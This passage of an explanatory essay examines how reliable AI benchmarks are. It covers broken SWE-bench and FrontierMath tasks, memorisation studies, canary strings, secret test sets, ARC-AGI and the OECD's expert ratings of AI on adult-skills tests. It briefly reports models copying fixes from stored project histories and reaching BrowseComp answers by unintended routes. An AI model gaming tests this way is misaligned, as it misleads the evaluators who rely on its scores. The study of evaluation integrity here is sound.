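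Faulty tasks affect forecasts as well. Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 87 per cent for the start of 2026, which is above 83.6, so models could reach it only by passing some faulty tasks. A forecaster could be right about how well AI would program and still be wrong about the score. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 people in a survey of forecasts for 2025. His worst result relative to the others was on SWE-bench Verified, where he expected more progress than there was. Faulty tasks may have been part of the reason, though he may simply have been too optimistic.

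### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 731 public tasks, 858 secret tasks and 276 tasks from start-ups' private code in *SWE-Bench Pro*. For the public tasks, they used only projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built from the code to share that software on the same terms. They expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. When OpenAI probed models on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

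Scores on the new benchmark were much lower. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 53.4 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. The 27-point difference cannot be attributed to contamination alone, because the tasks on Pro are also much longer. The average fix on Pro changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, and Deng and colleagues left out trivial edits. On SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two lines changed. Pro also covers programming languages other than Python.

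Comparing scores on Pro's public and private tasks doesn't solve this. GPT-5 scored 41.8 per cent on the public tasks and 15.7 per cent on the private ones, which come from start-ups, but a start-up's code may be harder to work with than a well-documented open-source project. The 858 secret tasks would make a fairer comparison, since Deng and colleagues chose them to mirror the public ones and set them aside for this purpose.

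The best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit of Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

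Some faults in Pro raise scores. The engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4 per cent of the benchmark was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The agents put this at 4.1 per cent.

Other tests reward mistakes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checked 100 tasks the day after OpenAI announced its switch in February. In one of them, the software has to decide whether a value "is not one of" a list. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the correct answer is "true", but the test accepts only "false". The project's programmers made this error and later corrected it, but the benchmark kept the old test.

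Models can also find an answer during the test instead of remembering it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' stored histories. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* says the organisation deletes the later history from each project and blocks internet access to prevent this. These measures don't affect what a model learned in training. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

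### How many points exposure adds

A model that can recite a fix might have solved the task anyway, so the share of tasks it recalls doesn't show how much of its score depends on memory. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate that dependence in *BenchChecker* by scoring models only on tasks whose fixes they had probably not seen.

They counted a task as seen if the model could complete rare snippets of the project's code and the fix was still in that code at the model's training cutoff. Completing the snippets would show that the project was in the model's training data. They didn't compare the model's fix with the original because two programmers can write the same short fix independently, and a model trained on the original can produce the same logic in different code.

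For the leading system in their comparison, this left 174 of the 500 tasks. It scored 78.8 per cent on all the tasks and 74.7 per cent on those 174, a drop of about 4 points. But the remaining tasks were harder. Developers had rated 15 per cent of them as more than an hour's work, compared with 9 per cent of the full set. If the system had solved tasks of each difficulty at its usual rate, it would have scored 76.3 per cent on this harder mix. Memory could account for the other 1.6 points, but with only 174 tasks, so could chance.

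Wu and colleagues found larger effects on tasks of one to four hours, where the top ten systems' scores fell by at least a fifth, though at most 25 such tasks remained after the filtering. Across all difficulties, a 2023 model's score fell by 42.5 per cent of its original value, and a 2025 model's by 5.2 per cent. These figures could also be too low, because a model may have trained on an older copy of the code containing a fix that programmers had since rewritten.

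Chen and colleagues disguised the projects instead. They renamed files and functions consistently, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Three models' scores on the 500 tasks fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. Rewording only the bug report lowered their scores by 0 to 2 points, so a test that changed only the report would have missed most of the effect.

They also tested the disguise on tasks the model could not have seen, which the large rewording studies of MMLU did not do. On 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, that model scored 17.3 per cent with or without the disguise, although it had lost 11.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that the disguise removed familiarity and did not just make the tasks harder. The evidence is thin, since 17.3 per cent is only 19 tasks and a proportional loss would have been four or five tasks. Familiarity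 also includes general knowledge of a codebase, as well as memorised fixes. A model that has learned Django's code has a real advantage when it works on Django, but not when it works on a company's private code.

Anthropic looked for memorised fixes in its own results for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared each solution with the original fix and estimated the probability that the solution was memorised. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models was suspected of memorisation. At its reference setting, this removed 8 to 15 per cent of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead had been 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on Pro, so memorised fixes probably account for only a small part of it. The result is weaker evidence about the 93.9 per cent score itself, because the older model may have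 memorised fixes too.

Anthropic calls this kind of detection "inherently approximate" and describes a case that shows why. Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested a solution to one task before it seemed to recall the original fix. It then submitted code with exactly the same helper functions. The model had almost certainly seen the answer, but it would probably have passed anyway.

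## Keeping test questions unseen

The attempts with SWE-bench Verified showed that it is hard to work out afterwards how much of a score comes from memory, so test makers also try to keep their questions out of the training data. They can ask developers to filter the questions out, or they can keep the questions secret, replace them regularly, generate new ones for each test, or do without a fixed set of questions.

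### Marker strings

A marker string, or canary string, is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in every file containing its questions. Developers can search their training data for the code and drop any document that contains it. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks. Many later benchmarks included BIG-bench's code, so a developer who filtered for it would remove their questions too.

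Markers take almost no effort to add, but they work only if developers look for them and everyone who copies a question copies its marker too. Someone who translates a question or discusses it from memory will probably leave the marker out.

A marker can also reveal exposure, because a model that can reproduce the code must have learned it from its training data. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce it, as could the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an earlier post, concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because people also put the code in blog posts about AI testing, and a model could have learned it from those without seeing any test questions.

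Google filters its data for the text of benchmark questions and ignores canary strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that this is weaker than filtering for the strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it also catches copies without the string, but said they would use both methods. Using both seems sensible, since a search for question text can miss a page that only discusses the questions.

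Neither filter helps if a model can search the web during the test. Anthropic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, from 82.62 to 82.07 per cent after a better check flagged 11 more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. The model still got five of the 11 right with the leaks blocked.

### Secret questions

The owner of a secret test keeps the questions and answers, runs each model on them and publishes only the scores. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare this with the SAT, an American university admission test. The College Board, which owns the SAT, keeps its current questions confidential and supervises the exam. It also forbids test-takers to share questions, and a pupil who breaks the rules can remember only a few of them.

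Questions are harder to keep secret when testing a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers. The tester has to send the developer every question in full, and the developer can store the questions and train on them later. Truong and colleagues conclude that AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT. Withholding the answers gives only partial protection, because a developer with the questions can pay experts to answer them.

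Test owners can keep their questions secret by running the systems themselves. For its face-recognition tests, NIST invites companies to submit their algorithms and runs them on private images. Developers of the leading language models rarely hand over their models, so test owners look for other protections. Scale AI, which runs a set of secret tests called SEAL, excludes models that may already have received the questions.

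The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Of these games, 25 are public and 110 are secret. The foundation uses 55 of the secret games to test hosted models, accepting a small risk of leaks, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. It set up its own game studio to produce the games and had ten people try each one. Testing one leading model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

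### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues argue that a test's owner should keep its content private and make its design public. By content, they mean the questions, the answer key, the marking rule and the method of combining marks into a score. The design is the skill the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures that skill. For example, the College Board publishes the SAT's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, so outsiders can judge the test without seeing the current questions.

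Keeping test content private gives developers an incentive to prepare broadly, because they can't work on exactly what the test covers. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which an employer rewards several kinds of work but doesn't reveal how much each will count. Withholding this information can work better than the best open scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows better than the employer which kinds of work come easily. The result depends on those assumptions, and Truong and colleagues accept that openness can be better when developers use the information to make real improvements.

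They want the design to be public because a test labelled "general intelligence" could consist mostly of programming questions without outsiders knowing. The test's owner may also have an interest in the result. Scale AI, for example, both ranks models and sells training data, so its clients may train on tasks resembling those in its tests.

The proposal is unclear about whether the marking rule would be published. Truong and colleagues list it as part of the content, which would be hidden, but elsewhere they include scoring criteria in the design, which would be published. This matters because many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were in the marking, and outsiders could find them only because they could read the programs that marked the answers.

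Some researchers would publish all the test questions and deal with contamination by continually adding new ones. Others consider secrecy the only way to get a reliable score, even if nobody can reproduce it. Publishing some questions and hiding the rest is more practical than either approach, but somebody independent still has to inspect the hidden questions.

### Hidden errors in FrontierMath

Only 12 of the original 350 problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics, are public. Mathematicians reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 had errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

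Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 per cent of the original benchmark. Mantell and Stewart report that all the models scored higher but their ranking stayed similar.

The errors may have made models look much less able than they were. In Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark, 128 of 300 problems needed correction or removal. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would have scored 57 per cent. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 per cent on the old version, which may have been close to the highest possible score. That maximum was probably somewhat above 57 per cent, since a model could still have passed some faulty problems.

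Publishing the FrontierMath problems might not have exposed the errors sooner. SWE-bench Verified was public, but OpenAI didn't audit it until about a year and a half after its release, roughly as long as Epoch took. However, an outsider found a wrong answer in SWE-bench Pro one day after OpenAI recommended it. A sceptical mathematician could check only the 12 public problems in FrontierMath.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to all of them and most of the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know. The connection became public when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25 per cent while other models scored less than 2 per cent, according to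 Fortune (2025). OpenAI ran that test itself, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page says it may have used more computing power or a different subset of problems than Epoch did.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, another LessWrong post, quotes a reply in which Epoch said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. Outsiders could check only by comparing the model's scores on problems OpenAI could see with its scores on problems OpenAI could not see.

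### Comparing the open and secret parts

Epoch AI has made that comparison for two later OpenAI models, in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. All the figures come from the uncorrected version. OpenAI could see the held-out problems but not their solutions for Tiers 1–3, and could see neither for Tier 4, the hardest part.

| Model and problems | Solutions available to OpenAI (% solved) | Held out (% solved) |
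|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18 | 50 |

The first row shows an apparent 10-point benefit from exposure. Only 53 of the problems were held out, so the 95 per cent interval for the difference is wide, from about −5 to +25 points, and the benefit could be zero or very large.

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the held-out problems. Epoch reasonably sees no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result, but the result isn't good evidence against overfitting either. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 100, so the held-out problems were probably easier. If they were about 40 points easier, that would mask a benefit of about 10 points from exposure.

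Testers could account for any difference in difficulty between the Tier 4 problems available to OpenAI and the held-out ones by running a rival company's model, since its developer had seen neither set. Suppose the rival scored 15 per cent on the available problems and 55 per cent on the held-out ones. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores of 25 and 55 per cent would then suggest that access raised its score on the available problems by about 10 points, though with only 48 problems the estimate would be rough.

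Even with equally hard parts and thousands of questions, the comparison detects only one kind of overfitting. Let *a* be the score a system would get without special preparation, *s* the points it gains by practising the test's style, and *m* the points it gains from having seen the public questions. Then

public score = a + s + m

secret score = a + s

The gap between the two scores is *m*, because *s* raises both equally. If *a* is 50, *s* is 20 and *m* is 5, the system scores 75 per cent on the public questions and 70 per cent on the unseen ones. The gap is only 5 points, although preparation has added 25 points to the public score.

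Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, believe something like this happened to the first two ARC benchmarks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A tester gave Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does. It had evidently trained on ARC material, but the ARC Prize Foundation publishes some puzzles for training. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much this raised scores, or whether it was deliberate.

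*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could prepare a model for secret puzzles without seeing any of them. A model invents puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After the model has practiced on millions of puzzles, most of the secret ones are likely to resemble at least one of them.

The foundation therefore made the secret games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and different in kind. This makes practice on the public games less useful, but the gap between public and secret scores no longer measures exposure to the public games, because scores on the secret games would be lower anyway. The official leaderboard also excludes systems that use a harness (added software that guides a model through a task) built for these games.

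In an early trial, researchers built harnesses around three of the games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of a game outside those three, but left it at 0 on another game outside them. The gains therefore carried over to some games and not others, although *ARC-AGI-3* presents the result as proof that such gains don't carry over to unseen games.

### Replacing and generating questions

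A test owner can also replace each set of questions after one use. Truong and colleagues cite an early sign that this matters. In 2023, GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and none of ten recent ones. If all 20 had been equally hard for it, the chance that its ten successes would all be on the older problems would have been about 1 in 185,000.

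Good questions take time to write, so sets of unseen questions are often small. In the second batch of First Proof, a series of research-level mathematics problems, the best model got six or seven of the ten basically right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). The standard error of such a score is about 15 percentage points, so a model could easily gain or lose two problems in the next batch without having changed. The next batch may also be harder or easier.

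Templates make new questions much less work to write. The problem about Maria's pencils could become "*N* boxes of *K* pencils, with *M* given away", and a program would calculate the answer, *N* × *K* − *M*. With 2 to 9 boxes, 6 to 20 pencils in each and 1 to 9 given away, the template gives 1,080 versions, even with the same name and object. The tester can generate questions during the test, so a developer gains little by storing them.

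But a system that learns the formula can answer all 1,080 questions and may be unable to do any other arithmetic. To avoid this kind of repetition, the ARC Prize Foundation considers two of its games too similar if a single program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Every pair of pencil questions would fail that check. Templates also work only for questions whose answers a program can work out, which excludes most essays and much professional work.

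### A list of skills instead of a set of questions

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, go further by using no fixed questions. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten areas, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. They then divide each area into narrower skills with a few example questions. Arithmetic, for instance, is worth 2 per cent.

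Hendrycks and colleagues provide examples only as illustrations, and solving them doesn't earn the marks. Graders test each skill by hand and can use the best tests available at the time. The researchers usually treat success on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They recommend rewording questions or asking similar but distinct ones to guard against contamination. They scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent.

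Developers can't train a system on test questions that haven't been written yet, and a system that learned every skill on the list would deserve its score. The framework also checks many abilities separately, so it relies less on the assumption that skills occur together, as they tend to in people. But each grader still has to choose a sample of questions. If the grader picks a well-known benchmark, the test will include that benchmark's leaked questions and faulty answers.

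The scores also depend on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may reach different totals, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader was reasonable. Induction, or finding a rule from examples, is worth 4 per cent, so one disagreement about it can noticeably change the total. A later grader with harder tests might give the same system a lower score.

### What a forecaster can infer

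A score on a public benchmark with a marker string is weak evidence of how a model will do on new questions, unless the developer also shows that its filtering worked. The score may still be a good basis for forecasting the next model's score on that benchmark, because leaks and practice will probably help that model too.

A secret test run by someone without a stake in the result gives a better estimate of how a system will do on new questions of the same type, but the forecaster still needs to know how many questions are faulty. Faulty questions put a hidden limit on scores in the old version of FrontierMath, so someone who extended the trend in those scores would have expected progress to slow as models approached that limit. The corrected version then raised the scores of models that had not changed.

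Scores on freshly written questions are good evidence of what a system can do when it is tested, but a trend across batches is unreliable unless the same older models are tested on each batch. A drop in those models' scores shows that the new batch is harder. Template questions allow a precise forecast for one type of problem, but success on them is weak evidence of how a system would do on the rest of a school examination.

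Forecasting scores on a skill list comes closest to forecasting general ability, but forecasters must agree on how to mark it. For example, no one can settle the forecast "AI will score 90 per cent on the AGI definition by 2028" until the forecasters have named the graders, the kinds of test they may use and what happens if they disagree.

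## How experts have rated AI on tests made for people

For many skills, nobody has run a good test on AI, so governments and forecasters rely on what experts think it could do. Between 2016 and 2022, the OECD showed computer scientists tests made for people and asked whether AI could answer each question. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements.

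The experts mostly agreed about reading but disagreed about everyday mathematics, mainly because they had different kinds of AI system in mind. Some judged whether AI could get the score, and others judged whether it had the ability that the score would indicate in a person.

### Why the OECD used human tests

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) is the fullest account of this work. Its opening chapter, *Setting the stage*, gives several reasons for using tests made for people. Teachers and education researchers usually know the skills these tests measure. AI's results can be compared with those of adults in different countries, age groups and occupations. A test question is also a concrete task, so an expert has to guess less than when rating AI on something as broad as "reading".

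The chapter also names two drawbacks. One is overfitting, and the other is that designers of human tests take skills such as eyesight for granted. One of the OECD's numeracy questions asks people to count bottles in a picture. Counting is easy for a machine, but packaging hides many of the bottles, which made the question mainly a test of object recognition for AI. The experts therefore gave AI their lowest rating on it.

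The question comes from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, known by the abbreviation of its parent programme, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). Its first cycle, from 2011 to 2018, covered about 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 39 countries and economies. In the literacy questions, people find, connect or judge information in texts such as job adverts, web pages and emails. The numeracy questions are mathematical problems from work and daily life, often presented in a table, map, graph or picture. The OECD also runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a large survey that tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science.

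PIAAC places questions and people on the same scale, which runs from below Level 1 to Level 5. Someone in the middle of a level answers about 67 per cent of the questions at that level correctly. In literacy, for example, an adult in the middle of Level 2 correctly answers 92 per cent of Level 1 questions and 26 per cent of Level 3 questions.

### The procedure in 2021

In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days and judged whether AI could solve each PIAAC question, answering yes, maybe or no. The OECD's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* concluded from their answers that computers were close to matching most adults in the skills PIAAC tests.

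The OECD repeated the exercise in December 2021 with six of the same experts and five new ones. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes the steps:

1. The experts received the test a week before the survey opened. They then had two weeks to rate 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions online.
2. For each question, they gave their confidence that AI could do it as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, or chose "don't know". A rating of 0 meant a firm no, 50 meant maybe, and 100 meant a firm yes.
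3. They had to imagine one system for literacy and another for numeracy. A research team would have one year and USD 1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test.
4. Ten days after the survey, they met online for four hours. Each expert could compare their own ratings with the group's average, and they discussed the questions that had divided them most.
5. They could then change their ratings. None of them did.
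6. The OECD counted ratings of 75 and 100 as yes and ratings of 0 and 25 as no, and left out the rest. If most of the remaining votes were yes, it counted the question as one that AI could solve.

AI's predicted score was the share of questions that a majority of experts judged it could solve, excluding three tied questions in each subject.

Step 3 had to allow for preparation because nobody had built a system for PIAAC. The experts could assume, for instance, that the team would train a model on relevant examples. But such training can raise a score more than it raises ability, so a rating of 100 per cent meant only that AI could answer the question after special preparation, and did not show how much else the prepared system could do.

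The procedure is a looser version of the Delphi method, in which experts rate independently, learn how the group answered, and rate again until they agree. Discussion helps most when people disagree because some know facts that others don't. It helps less if they are answering different questions, which may be why nobody changed a rating.

### Agreement on literacy, disagreement on numeracy

The table shows the main results. The numeracy figures come from 15 experts, including four additional specialists who rated those questions in September 2022 under revised instructions.

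| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI's predicted score (%) | 80 | 66 |
| Average size of the majority (%) | 78 | 62 |
| Questions with two-thirds agreement | 48 of 57 | 18 of 56 |
| "Maybe" and "don't know" answers (%) | 20 | 12 |
| Score of an average adult (%) | 50 | 57 |
| Score of a Level 3 adult (%) | 67 | 74 |

The literacy score for 2016 was 55 per cent when the OECD recalculated the earlier ratings by the same majority rule. A rise was plausible, because large language models had appeared in 2018 and greatly improved results on reading benchmarks. The 2021 score changed little when the OECD required a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one. Only the score on the hardest questions changed much, from 70 to 86 per cent, a figure based on only seven questions.

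The numeracy score is much less reliable. With 12 per cent of answers left out, about 13 of the 15 experts voted on a typical question. If 13 people each tossed a coin, the majority would average 61 per cent, almost the same as the 62 per cent in the table. For literacy, where about nine experts voted on a typical question, coin tosses would give 64 per cent, well below the actual 78 per cent.

The experts were surer of their answers on numeracy than on literacy, choosing "maybe" or "don't know" less often, but they also disagreed more. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* reports that five of the 15 had average numeracy ratings between 0 and 20 per cent, and four between 80 and 100. (The OECD's summary chapter counts five in each group.) The two groups' ratings largely cancelled each other out, and a single vote often decided whether a question counted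 as solvable, so the 66 per cent is a poor guide to what any particular expert believed.

AI's predicted score on the numeracy questions was highest at Level 2, at 75 per cent, compared with 67 per cent on the easiest questions, 63 per cent at Level 3 and 40 per cent on the hardest. People, by contrast, do best on the easiest questions, and a Level 2 adult gets 89 per cent of them right. Questions like the one about the bottles may explain part of the difference, since the easiest questions for people can require skills that AI lacked.

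### Two readings of one question

Experts asked whether AI can do a test have interpreted the question in two ways. Some considered whether someone could build a system for the particular items on the test, and they mostly gave high ratings. Others considered whether a system could also handle similar items outside the test, and they gave lower ratings.

One of the numeracy questions that divided them shows a salesperson's logbook and asks how much the company should pay back for the last trip. The solver multiplies the miles driven by a rate per mile and adds a fixed daily amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trip was 240 miles in one day, at 50 cents a mile plus 40 dollars a day. The answer is

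240 × 0.50 + 40 = 160 dollars

Some experts rated AI high on the logbook question, arguing that a team could fine-tune an existing question-answering system on enough similar tables. Others accepted that fine-tuning might solve this question but rated AI low because they doubted that one system could solve it and the other 55 numeracy questions on the test.

An expert who thinks this way is close to giving one answer 56 times. This would explain why some experts rated AI near zero on almost everything, including sums that a pocket calculator can do. It also means that the test's length gave little protection against the ambiguity. Many unrelated mistakes on separate questions would have cancelled out, but an expert's interpretation affects all 56 answers in the same direction.

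The experts had a similar disagreement about a literacy question. It shows a short newspaper article with two bar charts, each ranking ten countries on a financial measure, and asks which two countries fall within a given range on one of them. The solver has to choose the right chart, find the bars of the right height and read off the names, and can ignore the article. The experts agreed that charts were still difficult for AI. The optimists thought a team could solve this by training a system on many similar charts, well within the allowance of one year and USD 1 million. The pessimists replied that no general system yet existed for arithmetic questions that mixed text, graphs and images, and that building one would take breakthroughs that could not be achieved within the allowance.

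The optimists' and pessimists' positions are compatible. A system trained on thousands of bar charts might answer the test question but fail if the newspaper had printed the same figures as a line graph. Which group was right depends on whether the system had to answer only the test question or also the line-graph version.

The OECD found the same underlying agreement among experts whose numeracy ratings differed. Both sides seemed to accept that a collection of narrow solutions could pass the test, and that AI with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. They disagreed about which of these two points their ratings should reflect.

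### One solver for each type of question

The instructions had tried to prevent this by asking for a single system in each subject. One of the optimists proposed a design that met this requirement but still kept to the narrow reading. Developers would train a separate solver for each type of question on a lot of similar material. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, would then send each question to the solver for its type. The logbook question would go to the solver for expense tables, and the bottles question to the solver for counting objects.

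The experts thought such a system was already possible, given enough training data, but called it "brittle" because small changes to the tasks could make it fail. Elliott uses the same word for AI systems whose results change greatly when a task changes slightly. For example, if the salesperson's company paid a lower rate after the first 200 miles, many people who could do the original sum would adjust. A solver trained only on the simpler formula might not, and the classifier would have no better solver to send the question to.

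An expert in the middle of the range suggested building the system from broader components, such as ones for understanding language, processing images and reasoning by analogy. Some of the pessimists favoured a single model that would learn from text, images and many types of task together. They expected this to produce more general ability, but thought the technique was too undeveloped in 2021 to deserve a high rating. Today's leading models are closest to this single-model design.

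The example shows why asking for "one system" was not enough. A classifier with 20 solvers behind it is one system in the sense that a user sends every question to the same place. Whether it has general ability depends on how well it answers questions that none of the solvers was built for.

### Why literacy suffered less

The experts also disagreed about what reading requires. Some thought a system could answer certain questions with "shallow" processing, such as picking the passage whose wording most resembled the question. Others thought a system would have to interpret what the text meant to answer the whole test and similar questions. The second group rated AI lower, but the gap between the groups was smaller than in numeracy.

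The type of question probably explains this. Most literacy questions consisted of text, and the experts found them similar to tasks that language software already did. A system built for the test would therefore have had much in common with a general reading system, and an expert would have given similar ratings with either in mind. The numeracy questions used more images, maps and tables, and companies had shown little interest in automating such problems. A team could still have built a solver for each problem, but together these solvers would have fallen far short of a general system.

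The experts agreed about literacy without crediting AI with a Level 3 adult's ability to read. They generally accepted that AI could solve most of the questions as isolated problems after training on enough similar ones, but added that systems trained this way would be limited to PIAAC and have no practical use. They also agreed that AI could not yet handle the whole literacy test as well as a strong human reader.

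The OECD warns that its comparison with adults does not mean that AI could do everyday reading and arithmetic as flexibly as people with the same score. It still uses the comparison to estimate that AI could affect the reading tasks of 59 per cent of workers, those who read daily at work and have literacy at Level 3 or below. This estimate holds only if AI has general reading ability, because the documents people read at work are not PIAAC questions. The experts' votes support a prediction about AI's test score much better than a prediction about its effect on work.

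### How one changed reading can move the result

A majority vote makes the choice of reading even more important. In an invented example, nine experts vote on 50 questions. One of them takes the narrow reading and votes yes every time, then switches to the general reading and votes no every time. The other experts' votes and AI itself stay the same.

| Number of questions | Votes before the switch | Votes after the switch | Can AI solve them? |
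|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 yes, 2 no | 6 yes, 3 no | Yes, before and after |
| 20 | 5 yes, 4 no | 4 yes, 5 no | Yes before, no after |
| 15 | 3 yes, 6 no | 2 yes, 7 no | No, before and after |

AI's predicted score falls from 70 to 30 per cent because one person in nine understood the instructions differently. If the OECD had averaged the votes instead, it would have fallen from 56 to 44 per cent.

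Averaging is steadier, but the OECD notes that an average near 50 per cent can reflect disagreement rather than middling performance. A question gets 50 per cent if half the experts vote yes and half vote no, but also if every expert thinks AI has an even chance. Readers need to see the spread of ratings to tell these cases apart.

### Did AI get worse at mathematics?

By the experts' majority votes, AI's numeracy score fell by 14 percentage points, from about 80 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent five years later. It fell by 35 points on the hardest questions, but there are only six of these, so a few changed verdicts could produce that drop. The OECD calls the result implausible because AI had not lost any mathematical ability in that time.

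The six experts who took part both times give a better comparison, because differences between people can't affect it. These are their average numeracy ratings:

| Expert | 2016 (%) | 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Davis | 19 | 48 |
| Art Graesser | 21 | 59 |
| Ken Forbus | 51 | 98 |
| Vasile Rus | 70 | 2 |
| Jim Spohrer | 91 | 98 |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98 | 95 |
| Average | 58 | 67 |

Four of the six experts raised their numeracy ratings, and Hobbs's barely changed. Rus, a specialist in language processing, lowered his from 70 to 2 per cent, explaining that he had assumed a more general system the second time. He was also the only one whose literacy rating fell, for the same reason. Without him, the average numeracy rating rises from 56 to 80 per cent, a gain of 24 points instead of 8.

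When the OECD applied its majority rule to these six experts alone, AI's numeracy score rose at every level of difficulty, including from 54 to 93 per cent at Level 3. Six people are too few to measure progress precisely, and the change in their average ratings was not statistically significant. But their results make it unlikely that the 14-point fall reflects a decline in AI's ability.

Changes in the group contributed to the fall. The three experts who had been most sceptical about AI's numeracy in 2016 all came back, while five more optimistic experts left. Two of the newcomers gave ratings as low as Rus's or lower. The 2016 experts may also have overestimated AI because they had little research to go on. That year, about half of the numeracy questions received at least three uncertain answers, compared with 18 per cent in the later assessment.

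It is unclear how much AI's numeracy improved between 2016 and 2021. In discussion, the experts suggested that it had probably not changed much, but most of those who rated it twice gave clearly higher ratings the second time. The OECD accepts that whether its result shows a rise or a fall depends on whose ratings it includes.

### Clearer instructions, and a new ambiguity

Some of the experts objected that education tests may not measure general ability when AI takes them. The OECD replied that this problem, overfitting to the test, is "common to all tests for evaluating AI". That is true, but the comparisons of public, reworded and secret questions have shown that the problem affects some tests more than others.

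The OECD also says that it tried to reduce the risk by telling the experts more about the skills behind PIAAC. No AI system sat the test in this study, so there was no fitted system to correct. What the OECD could change was the kind of system that the experts imagined, and it revised the instructions with this in mind:

- It gave the experts a summary of PIAAC's own framework, which defines each skill and describes where people use it, with nine sample questions of varying difficulty. It could not offer many more because PIAAC has a limited set.
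- It asked the experts to describe a system for the whole test before rating any question, and then to rate that system.
- It replaced the USD 1 million with the budget of a major commercial AI project, which the experts considered more realistic.
- It allowed small changes of format, so that a system would not fail merely because it could not click on an answer.

Four specialists in mathematical reasoning then rated the numeracy questions under these instructions. They said the task was clear and did not argue over how general the system should be. Their ratings still differed widely. One rated AI very low, another mostly high, and two in the middle.

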